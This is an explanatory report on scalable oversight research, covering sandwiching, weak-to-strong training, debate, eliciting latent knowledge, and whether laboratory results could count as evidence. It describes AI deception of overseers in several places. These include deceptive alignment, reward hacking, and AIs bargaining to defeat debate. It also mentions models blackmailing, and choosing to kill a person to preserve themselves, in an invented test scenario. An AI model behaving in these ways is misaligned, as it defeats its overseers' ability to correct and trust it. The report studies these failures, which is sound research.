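# Which laboratory results would change theorists' minds about scalable oversight

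## Scalable oversight, its two research camps and their experiments

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the goal as supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance, including where a model has knowledge that people lack or acts to mislead them. Researchers cannot test this directly, because nobody could check how well people had overseen a system that surpassed them at everything relevant. Instead, they put a weak overseer in charge of a stronger present-day model and use that gap in ability as an analogy for the gap between humans and superhuman AI. They disagree about how much such experiments can show, partly because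 they hold oversight methods to different standards.

### Judging work that one cannot check

Developers steer today's models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. This works well as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) explains why such methods may stop working, using the example of an AI assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Raters wouldn't know whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run.

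If the reviewer approves code that looks fine, training reinforces whatever made it look fine, which may not be its quality. Rejecting all code that is hard to understand avoids this problem but loses most of the benefit of having the assistant.

A milder version of the problem already exists. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) deals with "vibe coding", where a user describes a program in everyday language and a model builds it. The user often cannot fully specify what they want or verify the result.

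### Two standards of judgment

In this report, theorists are researchers who judge oversight proposals mainly by arguing about how they could fail. They ask whether a method would still work if training had produced the most harmful of all the models that would have scored equally well in training. Empiricists judge proposals mainly by experiments on existing models, and ask whether a method works on current models and will work on the next ones.

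Paul Christiano, first author of a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences that underlies much of RLHF, works to the theorist's standard and explains it in *My research methodology*. He looks for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story ending in "egregious misalignment", his term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between thinking up an algorithm and thinking up a story of how it fails. A story counts if it is consistent with what he knows about the world, even if it is unlikely. He uses this harsh test because finding one failure story is often quicker than working out how an algorithm behaves in practice, and because a method that passes does not rest on guesses about what future AI will look like.

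The best-known product of this approach comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that runs a vault holding a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan that looks best. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. Since the AI predicted the video correctly, it presumably has the information that the video is misleading. People might therefore train a "reporter", an added component that uses the AI's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer and hope that it still answers honestly in the hard ones.

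Two different reporters would pass that training. One translates the AI's own picture of events into human terms. The other predicts what a human watching the video would believe and reports that. As long as the humans are right about the training cases, the two give identical answers, so training does not favor either. Their answers differ only where the humans would be fooled, which is where people need the reporter. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter would emerge, and they consider that reason enough to keep looking for a better method.

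Christiano tests oversight methods the same way. In iterated amplification, the approach he is most associated with, AI assistants help a person evaluate what another AI does, for example by pointing out consequences the person missed. In his failure story, an AI finds an excellent model of the physical world through an enormous search. The search can't be split into pieces that a person could give to an assistant, so the assistants have no access to what the AI has worked out about events off camera. The overseers can refuse to use the AI's model, in which case less careful competitors overtake them, or use it and risk approving a plan that fakes the evidence.

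Jan Leike, one of the OpenAI researchers behind *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gives several of the empiricist's reasons in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He sets the modest goal of aligning one system capable enough to make more progress on alignment than its makers can. He holds that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, including in alignment research. He also relies on iteration, and on evidence from recent years that AI systems are turning out more favorable to alignment than they first looked. Someone who reasons this way needs to know how a method performs on the next model, with a chance to repair it afterwards, and has little use for knowing how it would behave on a model that nobody may ever build.

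Both standards can mislead. Iteration helps only with failures that someone notices, and the second reporter in the vault is a failure designed to go unnoticed. The worst-case test can reject methods that would work on every system people actually train. ARC more or less concedes this in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which says that the situations that defeat every known strategy may or may not arise in practice.

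The camps also overlap a good deal. Christiano is the clearest example, because he reasons from the worst case and is still fairly hopeful. In *My research methodology* he puts the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He also sees perhaps a 50% chance that theory will yield no big insights and only empirical work will matter, so he wants theory and applied work to run in parallel. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records him as relatively optimistic about iterated amplification, even though he tells a failure story about it himself.

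Christiano's essay *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* answers Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who is far more pessimistic. Christiano agrees that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the further claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments before then. Like Leike, he considers verification much easier than generation in virtually every domain. His research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he says that much of humanity's chance of survival may lie in easier cases. So he uses the worst case to choose research problems, not as a forecast.

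Empiricists make concessions too. Burns and colleagues write that the trust required in high-stakes settings will not come "from strong benchmark performance alone", and that researchers will have to understand when and why their methods work.

### Three kinds of analogy experiment

In sandwiching, non-experts oversee a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model check the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into a procedure, using her example of medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. People without medical training try to get only sound advice from it. They may prompt it, retrain it, test its answers for consistency or use any other oversight technique, but they may not ask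 a clinician or open a medical book. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded.

The clinicians become involved only at this point. They compare the model's behavior with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. The difference shows how far the technique falls short of expert oversight. The researchers then revise the technique and repeat the exercise, hoping to arrive at one that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without the experts' verdict to guide them.

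Actual experiments usually simplify this. Bowman and colleagues let their participants talk to a fixed model but not retrain it. The participants answered multiple-choice questions, some from specialized exams and some about a story of roughly 5,000 words. For the story questions, a five-minute limit kept them from reading the whole text. The two datasets' answer keys replaced the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* keeps an expert evaluator, who takes no part in producing the software and judges it at the end.

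Weak-to-strong experiments do without the human overseer. A small model takes that role, and the question is whether a strong model trained on its labels performs better than it does. Burns and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. They train a small model on correct labels for a task and record its score, the weak performance. This model then labels fresh examples, with whatever mistakes it makes.
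2. They train a large model on those flawed labels. Its score, measured against the correct answers, is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, estimates what the large model can do with good supervision.

The usual summary of the outcome is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which later studies such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) have taken over:

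PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model scores 60, the large model trained on its labels scores 72, and the large model trained on correct labels scores 80, which is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6, so weak supervision closed 60% of the gap. A PGR of 1 means the large model reached the ceiling despite the flawed labels, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than the small model.

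Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the level of performance. Scores of 90, 96 and 100 also give a PGR of 0.6, but the middle score means 4 errors in a hundred, compared with 28 in the first example. PGR is also unstable when the gap between the weak score and the ceiling is narrow. With a weak score of 78 and a ceiling of 80, a one-point change in the middle score moves PGR by 0.5.

The large model may do more than copy its teacher's errors, because if it can write complicated code, it plausibly has some internal representation of whether code follows the user's instructions. The weak labels then need only draw that out. Burns and colleagues contrast this approach with scalable oversight in a narrower sense, which means improving the overseer's judgment. The broader definition used here covers both.

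In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, on the idea that a debater has reason to tell the truth if its opponent can expose a lie. Julian Michael describes a common experimental version in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters can read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read. Each defends one of two answers to a question about the story and may support it with quotations that the system certifies as genuine. The judge then chooses an answer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the goal is for the judge to approach the accuracy of someone who has read the story.

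The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a randomly assigned answer. The consultant therefore defends the wrong answer half the time, with no opponent to contradict it. Michael treats this as a stand-in for RLHF, but it sets a low bar. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating it amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. In "open" consultancy, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses as its baseline, the model argues for whichever answer it prefers. This is closer to how people use AI systems now, and it is harder to beat because current models usually prefer the right answer.

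But this reliance on current models' good behavior is a weakness of its own. Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. With a mostly truthful model, the judge would be very accurate but would provide no oversight. They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. Their measure is the logarithm of the judge's confidence in the true answer when the AI defends it, minus the logarithm of the judge's confidence in the false answer when the AI defends that one. If those confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference in natural logarithms is about 0.29, a modest advantage for honesty.

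### Why every experiment needs a known answer

All these designs depend on someone having the right answer, whether it comes from clinicians, a dataset's labels or a story the judge has not read. Without it, an experimenter could count how often the overseer accepted an output but not how often the accepted outputs were correct, and so could not tell a method that worked from one that produced convincing errors.

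Experimenters also need the correct answers to set up the test. In consultancy, they must know which side is false before they can assign a model to defend it. In weak-to-strong work, they train both the small supervisor and the ceiling model on correct labels, so they can't compute PGR without those labels.

These experiments stand in for a case in which superhuman models solve tasks that humans cannot evaluate. Burns and colleagues say that correct labels will not exist in that case, and that they use such labels in their experiments only for scientific purposes. They checked their methods against the labels many times during development, but held back their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. Bowman and colleagues went further and showed participants the correct answer after each question. They acknowledge that this removed one of the main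 difficulties of real oversight, which is deciding for oneself when a method has become reliable enough to use.

Using tasks with known answers also affects the model being tested. If people can solve a task, solutions to it or to something similar have probably appeared in the model's training text. Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage" and warn that it may make a model's abilities artificially easy to draw out, since superhuman knowledge would have no human examples behind it. They also worry that future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think and say, including their mistakes, whereas a large model has had little practice at reproducing the mistakes of a small one. A model that learned to give the answers its human supervisors expect would resemble the second reporter in the vault. Both differences would tend to make laboratory results look better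 than they should.

Sudhir and colleagues concede that the mechanisms that do well in their tests might do well only where the truth is available. Some theorists go further and argue that no laboratory result could count as evidence. Burns and colleagues would rather reduce the differences between the experiments and the real problem one at a time. For example, they suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest current models and checking whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. This would introduce real human errors, although adults would still have to know which of the children's labels were wrong.

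## What makes an experimental result a crux

A crux is a claim or outcome that would change someone's conclusion if it turned out the other way. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches a method for handling disagreements based on this idea. Two people who disagree about one claim look for a second disputed claim that would settle the original dispute for both. In CFAR's example, they disagree about school uniforms. One thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, and the other doubts it. If each would switch sides on uniforms after learning they were wrong about this, they have found a "double crux". CFAR counts this as progress even before anyone checks the facts, because the two now agree on what the facts would imply.

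An oversight experiment usually makes people only somewhat more or less confident. Nobody should go from rejecting debate to trusting it with superhuman systems because judges did well on one set of reading questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of a crux that allows for partial shifts. Its participants were 22 forecasters and domain experts, half of them worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and half skeptical. Over eight weeks they looked for questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would shift their estimates the most. A question ranked higher if its possible answers would cause larger shifts, weighted by how likely those answers were. In the study, a "red flag" is an outcome that would move someone a lot but is very unlikely. Red flags matter for oversight too, since a critic may care about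 one sufficiently bad failure without expecting to see it soon.

The participants found few questions that would bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to the participants' forecasts, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The worried group's most informative questions tended to be about alignment research, while the skeptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. An alignment result could therefore change the worried group's views without changing the skeptics'.

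Rosenberg and colleagues also give an invented example of a question that matters to only one side. Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% whether or not artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Bob puts it at 60% if AGI arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't, and he considers AGI very unlikely. If AGI arrived, they would agree, but only Bob would have changed his mind.

A conclusion can also rest on several results together. CFAR allows for someone with eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough. Such combinations are harder to score if the results tend to occur together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the same study, concedes that the researchers do not know how their questions are correlated, or therefore how people would react to several answers at once.

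### Statements that resemble cruxes

A forecast is a crux only for people whose views would change with the result. Someone can forecast that weak-to-strong training will recover more than half of the performance gap on the next generation of models, yet hold the same opinion of the method whether or not it does. One question in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues was whether an AI would reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines before 2030. For the median skeptic, the answer would have carried no information about the risk of catastrophe, but among the worried participants the question ranked tenth out of more than thirty.

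A research wish is a proposed experiment with no account of what any result would change. Having third-grade children supervise a strong model is a wish until someone says which outcome would make them trust the method more or less. Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposes training a model to answer questions that people can check, then testing whether it also answers honestly on kinds of question left out of the training. Christiano puts the chance of a strong positive result at about 50% and also says how each outcome should change people's views. Convincing falsehoods would be "a real challenge to the most optimistic views about alignment", and honest answers should eventually make pessimists "lighten up". He doesn't say how large either change should be.

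Criteria that people announce after seeing a result are the hardest to assess. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the problem with witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The court took a bad life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. Anyone who followed a single trial heard only one of these arguments and might have found it plausible. Similarly, a theorist who dismisses a good debate result because the questions were too easy may well be right, but readers cannot tell whether the same theorist would have counted a bad result on those easy questions as evidence against debate.

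Reasons given after an experiment have some value, because experiments expose flaws that nobody foresaw, but they are a poor record of whether anyone changed their mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) reports what scholars said after running joint studies with their intellectual opponents. About 34% described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and about 41% said it was complicated. Some objected to the question, and one argued that scientists' priors are irrelevant to science. An outsider can do little with such answers without a record of what these people believed beforehand.

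### What a usable statement fixes

In an adversarial collaboration, as Rosenberg and colleagues describe it, both sides agree in advance on the kinds of data that would move each toward the other. A statement about an oversight experiment can do this job if it fixes the following:

- The claim at stake. "Debate works" is too vague. "Debate will keep judges accurate when the debaters are superhuman" is a claim that people can put a probability on.
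- The experiment, including the models, the overseers, the tasks and the baseline. A debate result means something different depending on whether the baseline is ordinary or open consultancy.
- The threshold that separates success from failure. A threshold for PGR also needs a minimum gap between the weak score and the ceiling.
- The credence before the experiment, meaning the probability that the person gives to the claim.
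- The credence after each possible outcome, including an inconclusive one.
- Who decides which outcome occurred, and how they settle disputes.

People tend to underestimate how much work the last item takes. The METR question lists three capabilities and requires a demonstration in real-world conditions or a close simulation. Whichever project runs the test decides what counts as "effective" by its own standards. If several projects reach different conclusions, a panel of experts determines the majority view, and another panel decides which projects resemble METR closely enough to count. An oversight experiment would need similar ways to settle objections that the judges had seen the answers or that the debaters were too weak to make a good case.

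Some people object to stating credences at all. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research center at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, and that a single probability hides this. Its example is a six-sided die with a star on one side and possibly on three others, so the chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. Someone in that position can still give a range of credences. They can also say how strongly a result would count as evidence, because that doesn't depend on where in the range they start.

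### A worked example

The likelihood ratio expresses that strength. It is how much more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule says how to use it:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, someone gives a 30% probability to the claim that an oversight method holds for superhuman systems. They think a planned experiment has an 80% chance of succeeding if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. The second figure is high because a method can succeed in the laboratory for reasons that won't carry over, such as pretraining leakage.

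The claim starts with a probability of 30%, or odds of 3/7. A success has an 80% chance if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 4/3. This raises the odds to 4/7, a probability of 4/11 (about 36%). A failure has a 20% chance if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 1/2. This lowers the odds to 3/14, a probability of 3/17 (about 18%).

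Before the experiment, the overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66. The average of the two later credences, weighted by how likely each outcome is, comes to

0.66 × 36.4% + 0.34 × 17.6% = 30%

This is the starting credence, and the agreement is no accident. Yudkowsky calls the general rule conservation of expected evidence. For any claim H and possible result E,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

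A theorist who would lose confidence in scalable oversight after a failed experiment must gain some after a successful one, because their current confidence should equal the average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. The gain can be very small. If they are 95% sure that a method will succeed on today's models, their confidence can fall 19 points after a failure and rise only 1 after a success. So a theorist can consistently change their mind very little after a good result, provided that they expected it and would have taken a bad one seriously.

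The rule describes what someone should expect while they are still unsure whether the claim is true, so experiments can still teach something on average. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example with two equally likely hypotheses, in which the true one ends up at 60% on average. In the oversight example, the average later credence is about 33% if the method holds for superhuman systems and about 29% if it doesn't, so the experiment moves beliefs slightly in the right direction.

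The failure moves this person about twice as far as the success, 12 points against 6, because they considered failure less likely. Under the rule, the two shifts must balance once each is multiplied by its probability, so the less likely outcome always causes the larger change. Successes are more informative than failures when the overall chance of success is below 50%. For example, with a harder test that the method had a 40% chance of passing if the claim were true and a 20% chance if it were false, a success would raise the credence from 30% to 46%, while a failure would lower it only to 24%.

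Rosenberg and colleagues combine the size and the probability of such shifts into one figure, the value of information. It is the average improvement in a forecaster's log score, the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. For each outcome, the gain from moving from credence p to credence q is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and the value of information is the average of these gains, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The last column below compares it with the value of being told for certain whether the claim is true. Every row starts from a credence of 30%, and the numbers are again invented.

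| Chance of success if the claim is true / false | Credence after success | Credence after failure | Value compared with a certain answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% / 60% | 36% | 18% | 3% |
| 40% / 20% | 46% | 24% | 3% |
| 60% / 60% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 95% / 5% | 89% | 2% | 70% |

For at least half the participants in each of their groups, Rosenberg and colleagues found a question at least 5–10% as valuable as knowing the final answer for certain. They illustrate the lower end with a worried participant whose estimate starts at 25%, would fall to 6.2% if an outcome with a 20% chance occurred, and would otherwise rise to 29.7%. By that standard, the experiment in the top row is fairly weak evidence, though it could still be worth running if it is cheap.

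Many disputes over oversight experiments concern the gap between the two percentages in the first column. Someone who argues that the laboratory differs from the real problem is in effect claiming that a method would succeed in the laboratory about as often if it were going to fail later as if it were going to work. If that is correct, the experiment belongs in the third row and its result should not change anyone's mind.

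Repeating an experiment helps less than multiplying the likelihood ratios would imply. Three successes with a ratio of 4/3 each would raise someone's confidence in a claim from 30% to about 50%, and a single failure would undo more than two of them. This calculation assumes that the results are independent given whether the claim is true. Three debate experiments that use the same story questions might not be, because they could all succeed for the same irrelevant reason.

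### Three claims at stake

The worked example concerned superhuman systems, but the same result also bears on the more modest claims that the method works on this task with these models, and that it will work on the next generation of models. The most ambitious claim is that it works however capable the models become. A large, careful experiment can nearly settle the claim about this task while barely changing the odds on the most ambitious one.

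Two people can therefore accept every number in a paper and still draw different conclusions. Suppose non-experts using some oversight method catch 90% of a model's errors. An empiricist with Leike's modest goal of building one aligned AI researcher may be substantially encouraged, because that goal mainly requires the method to last for a few more model generations. A theorist who wants a method with no plausible way to fail may agree that it will last that long and still be unmoved. They would make progress by stating separate probabilities that the method will work for the next few generations and that it will work without limit. The second probability can't consistently be higher than the first, because a method that works without limit also works for the next few generations.

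Nate Soares, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) why success may be weak evidence for the most ambitious claim. Before making Bob the dictator of a country, people might make him mock dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. A Bob who would abuse real power has good reason to behave while the townspeople can still remove him, so he is almost as likely to behave well there as a trustworthy Bob. His good conduct is good evidence about how he will run the town, but its likelihood ratio is close to 1 on whether he would abuse real power.

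A theory about very capable systems may also make no direct prediction about current ones. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025) describes this difficulty in consciousness research, where rival theorists designed experiments together. Theories that an experiment did not test directly sometimes needed extra assumptions to make any prediction, and their proponents then had little confidence in those predictions. Christiano was in a similar position in 2021. He worried most about models learning to tell people what they want to hear, but he did not expect this failure in systems like GPT-3. If such systems failed to answer honestly, he expected more mundane causes. If they did well, he would become more convinced that this failure was the main remaining reason for pessimism about generalization.

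Failures can be disputed in the same way. An optimist can accept that a method failed on this task but argue that the model was too weak and that the next generation will do better. On this view, failure was likely even if the method will eventually work, which brings the result's likelihood ratio closer to 1. Christiano thinks this argument has limited force against his own experiment, which tests only subjects that the model already understands well enough to use in its predictions. If the model understands what a French sentence implies and still doesn't report it accurately, he sees little reason to expect a smarter model to do so just because it is smarter.

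## The argument that no laboratory result could count

Some theorists extend Soares's point about the mock dictator to oversight experiments in general. The argument runs as follows:

1. The failure that matters appears only once a model can deceive or overpower its overseers.
2. The models in analogy experiments can't do this, or the experimenters hold the correct answers and would notice.
3. So an experiment will probably succeed whether or not the method would hold later.
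4. So a success is almost no evidence that the method will hold later.

If all of this is correct, an oversight experiment belongs in the third row of the table above, and repeating it would not help.

### Who makes the argument

Yudkowsky made much of this argument in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He argues that developers have to train an AI while it is too weak to be dangerous, and that the resulting good behavior must then carry over to very different conditions. He grants that people can learn many things from weak systems, but he expects some problems not to appear in them and others to return after a first patch seemed to fix them. His main example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. Once an AI understands its situation well enough to do this, he argues, its behavior is no longer reliable evidence of anything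 it might want to hide, including how intelligent it is.

He also objects to schemes that set AIs against each other, such as debate. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to reason about each other's code and make bargains, so an AI assigned to check a dangerous design might approve it in return for a share of the gains. He thinks human-level intelligences can't make such bargains, so on his view today's debaters would show no sign of the problem.

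Soares expects the danger to come at what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities suddenly start carrying over to many new domains but its alignment does not. He illustrates this with someone who scans mammals' brains throughout their evolution and becomes good at decoding what the animals see. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scans no longer make sense. He expects that the kind of reporter ARC wants to train will fail in the same way, just as the AI becomes dangerous.

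In a written discussion with Christiano in December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture made a version of the argument that relies less on deception. He expects AI systems to change how they represent knowledge as they interact with the world. A model might begin keeping notes on the internet, and tools that look only inside the model would then miss part of its thinking. Alfour calls such changes phase shifts and doubts that anyone can predict when they will happen. Until a system can learn new things and act in the real world, he expects laboratory results to provide little evidence of how it will behave there.

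One forum writer, replying to an essay that called AI easy to control, states the conclusion most directly. The writer had predicted that systems below human level could oversee one another without killing everyone, and considers this little evidence that such systems could oversee a superhuman one.

People who make this argument don't need to claim that alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed, but he complains that the most important feedback arrives too late to use.

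### Whether milder failures appear earlier

In the discussion with Alfour, Christiano said this depends on the type of failure. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in ways the designers did not intend, and in the extreme case an AI could do it by seizing control of whoever assigns the reward. Christiano thinks researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether they are reducing it in a way that should carry over to the extreme case. He is less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. If deceptive alignment is a real problem, he sees a better than even chance that researchers can study it in the same way, but he concedes that it might not appear in the laboratory at all.

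Yudkowsky's list also allows for some useful early evidence. He suggests that someone with no other information might place deception of the programmers about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems. About half of the problems would then appear before it, while behavior was still a fairly good guide. Researchers can also provoke later problems on purpose. He thinks this helps only if they foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that also work on the real problems, and he doubts that they can. These are good reasons to expect laboratory evidence to be incomplete, but they don't show that it is worthless.

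Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite failures of current models in the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) reproduces the list, which includes Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming, and several models choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario that Anthropic invented. If these are early forms of the failure that matters, then that failure begins before models can overpower people. Otherwise, they are weak support for the book's thesis.

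Christiano pressed Alfour on a similar point. He argued that if models often change how they represent information, researchers can study the changes now, and that if such a change happens only once, someone should explain why it would come at about the same time as catastrophe. Alfour answered that it needn't coincide with catastrophe, only come too late for people to study it properly. This claim about speed is weaker than the claim that no early version exists.

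They also discussed how a gap might open between an AI and its overseers. Alfour imagined a supervising AI that helps people judge plans reaching one day ahead. A planning AI learns to avoid bad plans of that length, then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a bad long-term plan, which the people and their supervising AI approve. Christiano asked what would improve the planner but not the supervisor, since in his scheme both are parts of one model and see the same data. Alfour answered that the planner would learn general methods of thinking by acting in the world. Christiano replied that this didn't explain why the supervisor couldn't use them too, or why the planner would want to disempower anyone. His reply is strongest when the planner and supervisor share a model, so it is weaker for an experiment with a small, separate overseer.

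### Whether today's models can fool their overseers

In consultancy, a model that defends a wrong answer about a story deceives the judge whenever it is persuasive enough. The judge never sees the experimenters' answer key before deciding, so the key only lets the experimenters count how often the deception works. The second step of the argument therefore confuses the overseer, whom a model may well fool, with the experimenter, whom it usually can't.

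A theorist can answer that the consultant deceives only because someone told it to. The AI that worries Yudkowsky would behave well until it was confident of success. An experiment with assigned answers shows how well judges resist a model that is trying to mislead them, but not whether a model would try without being told to. But someone who works to the worst-case standard already assumes that it would, so they have less reason than most to dismiss the result. They can still object that the model was too weak a liar. That objection implies that judges should do worse against more persuasive models, which experimenters can check.

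Researchers have a harder time reproducing a situation in which a model could overpower people. The forum writer argues that nobody will be able to trick a sufficiently smart AI into believing that a simulation is real. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can reproduce a toy version of the situation, but he expects training against the bad behavior there to produce shallow patches that would almost certainly break in a superintelligence. Measuring how often judges choose the right answer doesn't address either worry.

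### Whether anyone forecast the successes

Theorists who say that success was likely all along could have given a probability beforehand. The forum writer reports having predicted the present situation but cites no dated forecast. Yudkowsky's list predates the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, and in it he warns that problems may not show up in weaker systems. But "may" also allows for problems that do show up, and he doesn't predict there that non-experts will oversee a model well or that a strong model will outperform its weak teacher. Soares makes a similarly loose statement about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. He calls current progress consistent with never reaching the field's more ambitious targets, but a theory can be consistent with that progress without having made it likely.

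Yudkowsky has applied a stricter rule against himself. In late 2021, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked him whether the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, counted in favor of Christiano's view of AI progress. Yudkowsky said that they were some evidence for a similar view held by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. By that rule, theorists earn little credit for oversight successes they explained only afterwards. Yudkowsky also accepted a proposed sandwiching test, with qualifications, so he doesn't seem to hold the argument in its most sweeping form.

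None of this shows that the theorists' probabilities are wrong, and an optimist can just as easily say afterwards that success was unlikely unless the method was sound.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues turn this into a general accusation. They run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. They call a theory of how AI training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about superintelligence, though they don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly one. They say Yudkowsky and Soares's theory most naturally predicts that current models would plot against people. Millions of people use these models every day, often in situations unlike anything in training, and rarely if ever catch them doing so.

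Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated some of this in their book, where they argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives because its makers kept training it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of anybody. In their example, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may plan to poison everyone, but the poisoning plan is implausible without specific evidence. The comparison has limits, because people consider poisoning unlikely from long experience of coworkers, and they have no experience of superhuman AI. It also leaves out the chatbot's training, since nobody selected the coworker by rewarding displays of generosity.

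The accusation about Yudkowsky and Soares's record is harder to answer. Barnett and colleagues say that the two predicted neither the rise of language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave, and that each time the evidence seemed to go against them, they said their theory had always allowed for it.

S.K. replies to the essay passage by passage in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. points out that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity would gain nothing by it. Models can probably also detect when people are testing them, and one that doesn't expect to escape may not try. This is a good answer to the claim that everyday experience has refuted the theory, but it doesn't show that present behavior could test the theory.

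A commenter on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argues that much of the case for AI risk has to be logical. If a person can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a more capable model might find it too, which is a reason for concern before any model has done it. The commenter adds that when researchers produce such behavior, skeptics call the setting artificial. So both sides have ways to dismiss unwelcome experiments.

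*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* made an earlier version of the essay's charge. In a discussion of it, one defender conceded that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true, but still thought that evidence could change people's minds about the book's claims. Yudkowsky reportedly answered an earlier critic that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them. Another defender compared this to forecasting the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. But climate scientists also predict averages for the decades in between, which anyone can check.

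Another defense is that a theory is testable only relative to a rival. Someone who warns that a fire will kill a dog makes different predictions from someone who thinks the fire will go out. But if the rival expects the fire to burn hotter and somehow spare the dog, the two make the same predictions until the end, and neither theory is more testable than the other. A critic objected that theories can also differ in how much they rule out, since "the sky may or may not be green" rules out nothing.

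If a pessimist and an optimist both expect an oversight method to work on current models, its success can't favor either of them. An optimist who cites that success as evidence for optimism makes the same mistake as a pessimist who claims it as a confirmed prediction. But a theorist who won't say what to expect from the next experiment has ruled out nothing, and the optimist's also expecting success doesn't excuse the refusal.

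### Updating on failures but not on successes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, made a related complaint in a talk in December 2025. Many people became more worried when they saw Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Carlsmith thinks they should have become less worried when later models did not behave like Sydney. He says some of them learn a lot from failures of alignment but refuse to learn anything from the ways in which it has been easy. He still finds it plausible that AIs trained with current methods will have strange motives.

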